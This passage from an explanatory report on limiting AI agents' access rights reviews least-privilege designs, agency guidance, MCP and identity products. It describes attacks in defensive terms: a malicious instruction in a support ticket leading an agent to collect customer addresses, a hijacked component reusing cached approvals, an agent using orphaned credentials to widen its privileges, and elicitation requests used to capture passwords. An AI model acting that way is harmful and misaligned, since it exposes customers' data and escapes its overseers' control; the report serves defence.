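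At one lookup a second, the agent would collect the addresses in a little over eight minutes, well within the 60-minute limit that elastic least privilege sets on reading. Even a ten-second lease would expose ten customers. Each lookup is allowed, and so is the reply, but the harm comes from combining them.

Zhu and colleagues say that MiniScope offers no guarantee against attacks that stay within the permissions already granted, and Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that need only the least privilege for the task. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a call is permitted but the evidence that justified it is out of date. For example, an agent might send a replacement to a customer's old address even though the customer corrected it an hour ago.

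Action-level checks address part of this by examining what each call would do. For the late order, the customer-records server could take the customer's number from the ticket system and refuse to return anyone else's record. The malicious instruction would then fail at the first lookup. A second check could restrict the reply to the person who opened the ticket. The agent would hold the same two rights, but for this ticket they would reach only one customer.

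*Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes deriving such limits from the user's request, including values like an account number or transfer amount. If the agent tries a different value, the system asks the user. It also asks when the request leaves the values open, as in "read this file and follow the instructions", because the file could contain anything. Asking is safer, but it brings back some of the prompts that automation was supposed to remove.

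Many companies will have to add these checks themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined three common software kits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three control which tools an agent has, but by default they don't authorise each call, based on its actual values, before running it. A developer who gives an agent a refund tool therefore can't assume the kit will check the recipient or the amount.

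Checks on single calls may still miss a harmful sequence, so some designs restrict combinations. Some rules in *AgentCap* stop an agent from holding certain dangerous pairs of rights at once, and others require it to gather specified information before changing anything. In the three-source system, an attacker who waits for a task from a senior employee may gain broader rights, but the banned combinations stay blocked no matter who issues the task.

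Elastic least privilege is difficult to apply to a support agent because the agent's ordinary work requires the combination that the approach forbids: reading text from strangers, looking up private data and sending messages outside the company. A strict ban would stop the agent from answering any ticket that requires a customer record. Parkinson and colleagues would allow an exception approved by the owner, or a trusted step that cleans the information before passing it to a separate session.

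For example, one agent could read the ticket and pass on only the ticket number and a category such as "late order". A second agent, which never sees the customer's text, would look up the record and write the reply. Its answers would be less personal, and staff would have to handle unusual questions. The company would also have to consider the two agents' permissions together, since *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) warns that permissions spread across several agents can combine. If the first agent could add a free-text note for the second, the note could contain the malicious instruction.

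## What do official guidance and current products provide?

Most of the controls in the earlier sections appear in government guidance, industry standards or products that companies already use. But the guidance is voluntary, and each product controls only the access that passes through it. A company with several products still has to connect their controls and cover any access that none of them controls.

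### What the six agencies recommend

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies give detailed advice on agents' access. The advice consists entirely of recommendations, and the agencies describe it as general material, not legal advice. Binding duties come from other sources, such as the regulations that lead many organisations to run access reviews.

| Control | What the agencies recommend | What they leave open |
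|---|---|---|
| Accountable owner | Define risk ownership in policy and assign responsibility for errors | Whether each agent needs a named person |
| Recorded justification | Record the chain of grants when agents delegate | Whether to record why each right is needed |
| Fixed expiry | Limit rights to the time needed and use credentials that expire with the job | How long a continuing right should last |
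| Removal of unused rights | Audit privilege changes regularly for drift | How often, and whether to remove a right after a period without use |
| Permission ceiling | Stop agents from modifying their own privileges | How to enforce this on a particular platform |

The agencies also want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity and an entry in a trusted registry. The organisation should periodically compare the registry with the agents that are actually running, and deny access to any agent or key that isn't in it. This would expose a forgotten agent but not a forgotten access right, because on day 300 the support agent is still in the registry and doing its job.

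One of the agencies' scenarios closely resembles the support agent. An organisation deploys an agent that sorts customer tickets and looks up account information. It adds another supplier's scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component, uses cached approvals to reach account-management functions, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend checking authorisation at every request, which would prevent the attacker from relying on cached approvals. But each check relies on the grants on file, so it will still approve a refund on day 300 if the refund right from day 90 has not been removed.

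Their advice on phased deployment needs a similar addition. The agencies suggest starting an agent with little access and autonomy, then increasing both as people learn how it behaves. This is sensible, but the support agent went from two rights to six in the same way. The agencies recommend rolling access back in response to failures, which gives no reason to reduce the access of an agent that works well. An appendix does advise withdrawing elevated rights as soon as a sub-task ends. A company following the phased approach should also apply that advice to whole phases, checking at each one which rights the agent no longer needs.

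The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this rules out the support agent, which reads customer records and for a time issues refunds. But the same guidance recommends human approval and just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions, so the agencies evidently expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks. The strict rule is still a useful starting point for those organisations, because the company would have to explain why it can't leave refunds to staff before it lets the agent issue them.

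### NIST's project

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 it published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper for a project that would demonstrate how existing standards can apply to agents. It imposes no duties and recommends no particular design. Instead, Booth and colleagues ask for help with questions that include:

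- How can an organisation establish least privilege when it can't fully predict, at deployment, what an agent will need to do?
- Can access policies change when an agent gains new tools or data?
- If an agent combines data from several sources, how sensitive is the result, and may the user see it?
- Should the information that identifies an agent be fixed, or should it change with the task?
- How can an organisation tie an agent's action to the person who authorised it?

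The paper covers agents inside an enterprise and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. Among the standards it lists, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) could help with privilege creep. SCIM gives systems a common way to create, update and remove identities, so one message could close an agent's accounts in several places, much as a company closes an employee's accounts when they leave. Someone would still have to notice that the agent's work had ended and send the message.

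NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). It then began a series of blog posts. The first, *Back to the Future*, treats most of the identity problems around agents as old ones that agents make worse. It lists entitlement creep as one reason access remains too broad and says just-in-time access is still far from universal. It also warns that an agent may find orphaned credentials and use them to gain more privileges. A company therefore has another reason to delete old keys, even those it has already removed from the agent's settings.

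The second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared on October 27 and sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, under these principles an agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and the system should separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try. The principles address privilege creep, among other threats. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten.

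NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) plans to end its project with a practice guide containing example systems and build details. The guide is still some way off, since NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* lists a draft project description as a later step. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies now use for AI.) A company that already uses agents will have to choose its controls before the guide exists.

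The principles call for people to step in when the stakes are higher, but officials disagree about how much human approval is practical. At an October 2026 event, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection said a person must always be involved, according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*. A security lead at the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies have enough staff to involve a person at every step. He preferred minimal privileges and continuous monitoring, and said he wouldn't give an agent his own privileges or roles. NIST partly supports the second view, warning that people who receive too many requests learn to approve them by reflex. The six agencies say that the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

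### OWASP and FINOS

The six agencies list the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026 as further reading. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks. The agencies recommend its work for threat modelling, which means working out how an attacker might misuse a system. Such lists can help a company decide what to test, but they create no legal duty. The agencies caution that existing frameworks, including OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications, may not cover attacks specific to agents.

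The *Agent Authority Least Privilege Framework* from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in financial services, contains two relatively testable requirements. An agent must receive only the tools, endpoints and scopes that its registered purpose requires. The system must also enforce permissions each time the agent uses a tool, and those permissions "MUST NOT expand during a session without explicit reauthorization". The framework binds only organisations that adopt it or agree to it in a contract, and the current version of FINOS's catalogue is labelled "DEV".

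The session rule would stop the support agent from acquiring a new right halfway through a ticket. It wouldn't affect the refund right on day 300, because the agent already has that right when the session begins. The purpose requirement could reveal the problem, depending on what the company registered. Refunds fit the purpose "help customers with billing problems" but not "answer tickets using order and pricing information", and in the second case an auditor can point to the mismatch. The weak and strong justifications for the refund right differed in the same way.

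The word "explicit" also needs a definition. If an authorisation server automatically grants a token with broader permissions when a Model Context Protocol (MCP) client requests one after a refusal, its log will show a new authorisation even though nobody decided to grant it. A company that adopts the FINOS rule should specify who or what may reauthorise an agent, and exclude the agent itself.

### What the Model Context Protocol covers

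As the first section described, MCP's authorisation procedure covers adding scopes but not dropping them. A company using MCP still has to decide who is responsible for each connector, why the agent needs each right and when that right should expire.

MCP relies on OAuth, so a grant can be no narrower than the scopes a service offers. NIST points to an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which lets an application request access in more detail than a fixed scope allows. A request could in principle specify refunds of up to $60 to one customer, where an ordinary scope might permit any refund. The Transaction Tokens specification aims to carry authorisation details along a chain of agents and services, so that access narrows as each passes work to the next. Neither helps if the payment company accepts only a simple API key.

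MCP also has a feature called elicitation, which lets an agent ask a person for more information during a task, such as when a request is ambiguous. But NIST warns that an agent could use it to ask for a password or other sensitive information and then impersonate the user. MCP's documentation also warns against this use. If an employee typed a password into such a request, the support agent could gain all of that person's access without a grant, an approver or an end date. The company should block requests for credentials in the agent's software and tell employees never to answer them.

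### Five controls in three products

Okta sells identity-management software, including a product specifically for agents. Okta's *Manage AI agents* describes four stages. A browser plugin first looks for new OAuth grants, which may reveal agents that nobody registered. An administrator then registers each agent and assigns it a human owner, who certifies its intended use and approves its access requirements. Next, the administrator defines "managed connections", which determine the resources the agent can reach. Finally, people periodically certify existing access.

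Okta's "owner" corresponds to Microsoft's "sponsor", not to Microsoft's "owner". A company that uses both products should choose its own names for these roles, or two people may each assume that the other decides whether access continues.

| Product | Mandatory accountable owner | Recorded justification | Fixed expiry | Automatic removal of unused rights | Ceiling the agent can't change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
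| Okta for AI Agents | Yes | Not documented | For people's access to agents; not documented for agents' own rights | Not documented; people certify access | Administrators limit the resources and, for some connections, the scopes |
| Microsoft Entra | Yes, the sponsor | With requests for access packages | Optional, through access packages | Recommendations only, in preview | A list of barred roles and permissions |
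| AWS | – | – | – | Recommendations only | Permissions boundary, if an administrator attaches one |

For Okta, "not documented" means the product's overview doesn't describe the control. The AWS row covers only Access Analyzer and permissions boundaries, and a dash marks a control that neither is designed to provide. Other AWS features may help with some of these controls.

Licences and release stages limit what a company can use. Okta's product was in Early Access in April 2026, and only Workforce Identity customers on its Identity Engine platform could use it. Microsoft's ready-made workflows for departing sponsors require an Agent 365 licence. A company shouldn't make a preview feature its only means of removing access, because the supplier may change the feature before general release.

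A "yes" in the table can also cover less than it appears to. Okta's plugin monitors managed browsers for OAuth grants, so it won't detect an API key that an employee pastes into an agent's settings. Managed connections can supply an agent with a token, a stored key or a service account. With a stored key or service account, Okta controls whether the agent gets the credential, but the outside service determines what the credential can do. For example, if a stored payment key permits every kind of refund, it still does after the agent is registered in Okta.

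Assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also reach outside systems through connectors, and a company can put the same five questions to their suppliers. It should check the answers with a harmless test connector:

1. Try to create the connector without naming an owner or a purpose.
2. Compare the scopes it requests with the tools it offers.
3. Set the shortest available end date, and try the connector again afterwards.
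4. Leave one right unused, and see whether anyone receives a notice.
5. Have the agent try to change the connector's settings.

Comparing scopes with tools can reveal excess access like the surplus that Zhu and colleagues found in ChatGPT's Gmail connector.

### Where product controls stop

Suppose the company manages the support agent's identity in Entra, runs its ticket system on AWS and issues refunds through a payment company that accepts only an API key.

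| Right | Where it comes from | Available controls |
|---|---|---|
| Read and answer tickets | An AWS role | Ceiling and usage findings |
| Read customer records and the finance report, access the shared drive | An Entra access package | Approval and end date |
| Issue refunds | The payment company's API key | Whatever the payment company offers |

If the company sets a 90-day limit in Entra, the agent loses access to the shared drive on day 240. It keeps the refund right, because Entra doesn't control the payment key. By day 300, the two rights have been open but unused for a combined 281 days, compared with 341 with no limit and 161 if the limit had covered both.

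Disabling the agent has the same weakness. The head of customer support can disable the agent's identity in Entra, but the payment key remains valid. Any program with a copy can keep issuing refunds until somebody cancels the key with the payment company.

The company can close this gap by keeping the key in a credential proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the payment company. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, says this is the only way to keep a static key from an agent. The support agent would ask the proxy for a refund without ever seeing the key. The proxy would verify the agent's identity, check the request, attach the key and forward the request to the payment company.

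A proxy can also impose limits that the payment company doesn't offer. For example, it could check each refund request against the billing team's list and refuse any that don't match. It could also stop accepting refund requests on day 120. Together with Entra's 90-day limit, this cutoff would reduce the idle time from 281 days to 101.

Thakker warns that a badly designed proxy creates new problems. If it attaches the key to any request an agent sends, it becomes a confused deputy. If all agents share one credential behind it, they look identical in the payment company's logs. If the key sits in a vault on the same machine as the agent, moving it there hasn't protected it. The proxy therefore needs to identify each agent separately, permit only listed destinations and keep its own log. It should also run where the agent can't change it.

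For agents that serve individual employees, the company may have to combine two sets of rights. Thakker recommends that such an agent keep its own identity and attach the employee's identity to each request, so that it can do only what both may do:

rights for this request = agent's rights ∩ employee's rights

This would have stopped the marketing analytics agent from giving a new employee customer data that the employee couldn't open directly. If a service accepts only one identity, the company's own gateway has to make the comparison. An agent that does a job for the whole business can instead run under its own identity, like Thakker's ticket-sorting agent, which reads the queue and can change only labels and routing.

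Most of the remaining work is record-keeping. No product in the table covers every right the support agent holds, so the company needs a single list for Entra, AWS, the payment company and any other supplier. A weekly script can compare that list with the rights in each system and report any right that has no record or still works after its recorded end date. If a supplier offers no way to read an agent's rights automatically, the accountable owner will have to check them by hand.

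The company also has to create the events that should prompt removal. For example, the form that closes a billing incident could include a question about whether any agent received access because of the incident. If the billing team had answered that question on day 106, the refund right could have ended that day, two weeks before its planned expiry.

### An order for a small deployment

A company with five agents like the support agent has about 30 rights to manage. It can do this without buying anything new:

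1. List every agent, connector and credential, and name an accountable owner and a backup for each agent.
2. Check that no agent can change its own access or approve its own requests.
3. Give each agent its own credential, choose the narrowest scopes available and switch off tools it doesn't need.
4. Record a purpose and an end date for every right that moves money, changes data or reads something sensitive. Put the end date in two people's calendars.
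5. Review all the rights every three months, and suspend any that the owner can't justify.

Assigning owners comes first because an end date does little good if nobody answers the renewal notice. Either the agent's work stops unexpectedly, or somebody extends every grant to keep it running. At five minutes per access right, the quarterly review of 30 rights takes two and a half hours.

Leases, automatic removal and software that infers permissions would probably take a company of this size more effort than they save. A limit on a server or proxy is worth having from the start for any agent that can make payments, even if it is the company's only agent.

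### An order for a large deployment

With 200 such agents, the company has 1,200 rights, and reviewing each for five minutes would take 100 hours. While people worked through the list, other teams would be adding to it. The company should therefore deal with new grants first:

1. Require an accountable owner, a purpose and an end date for every new grant. Change the defaults so that a new connector starts with the least access it can work with, and tools that a supplier adds later stay off.
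2. Set a permission ceiling for each type of agent, outside the agents' control.
3. List existing rights across all systems, starting with those that could do the most harm.
4. Give the existing rights end dates, and spread the dates out.
5. Suspend unused rights in small batches where the logs are reliable and someone can restore access quickly.
6. Introduce leases for high-impact actions.

Permission ceilings come early because one policy can cover 50 support agents before anyone reviews their individual rights. They also limit the damage if the inventory misses something. If one in ten of the 1,200 rights in the inventory can move money or change important data, the company can review those 120 in ten hours and check access to public catalogues later.

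If all 1,200 access rights expired on the same date, owners would probably approve most of the renewals without reading them. Spreading the end dates over 90 days would produce about 13 renewal decisions a day across the company.

*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), an industry guide from the Coalition for Secure AI, suggests different sections for risk managers, system architects and engineers, who will each have part of this work.

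Leases come last because each needs an automatic rule, and that rule needs its own owner, purpose and end date. A company that can't yet say who is responsible for a standing right to issue refunds will have the same trouble with a rule that grants that right for 20 minutes at a time.
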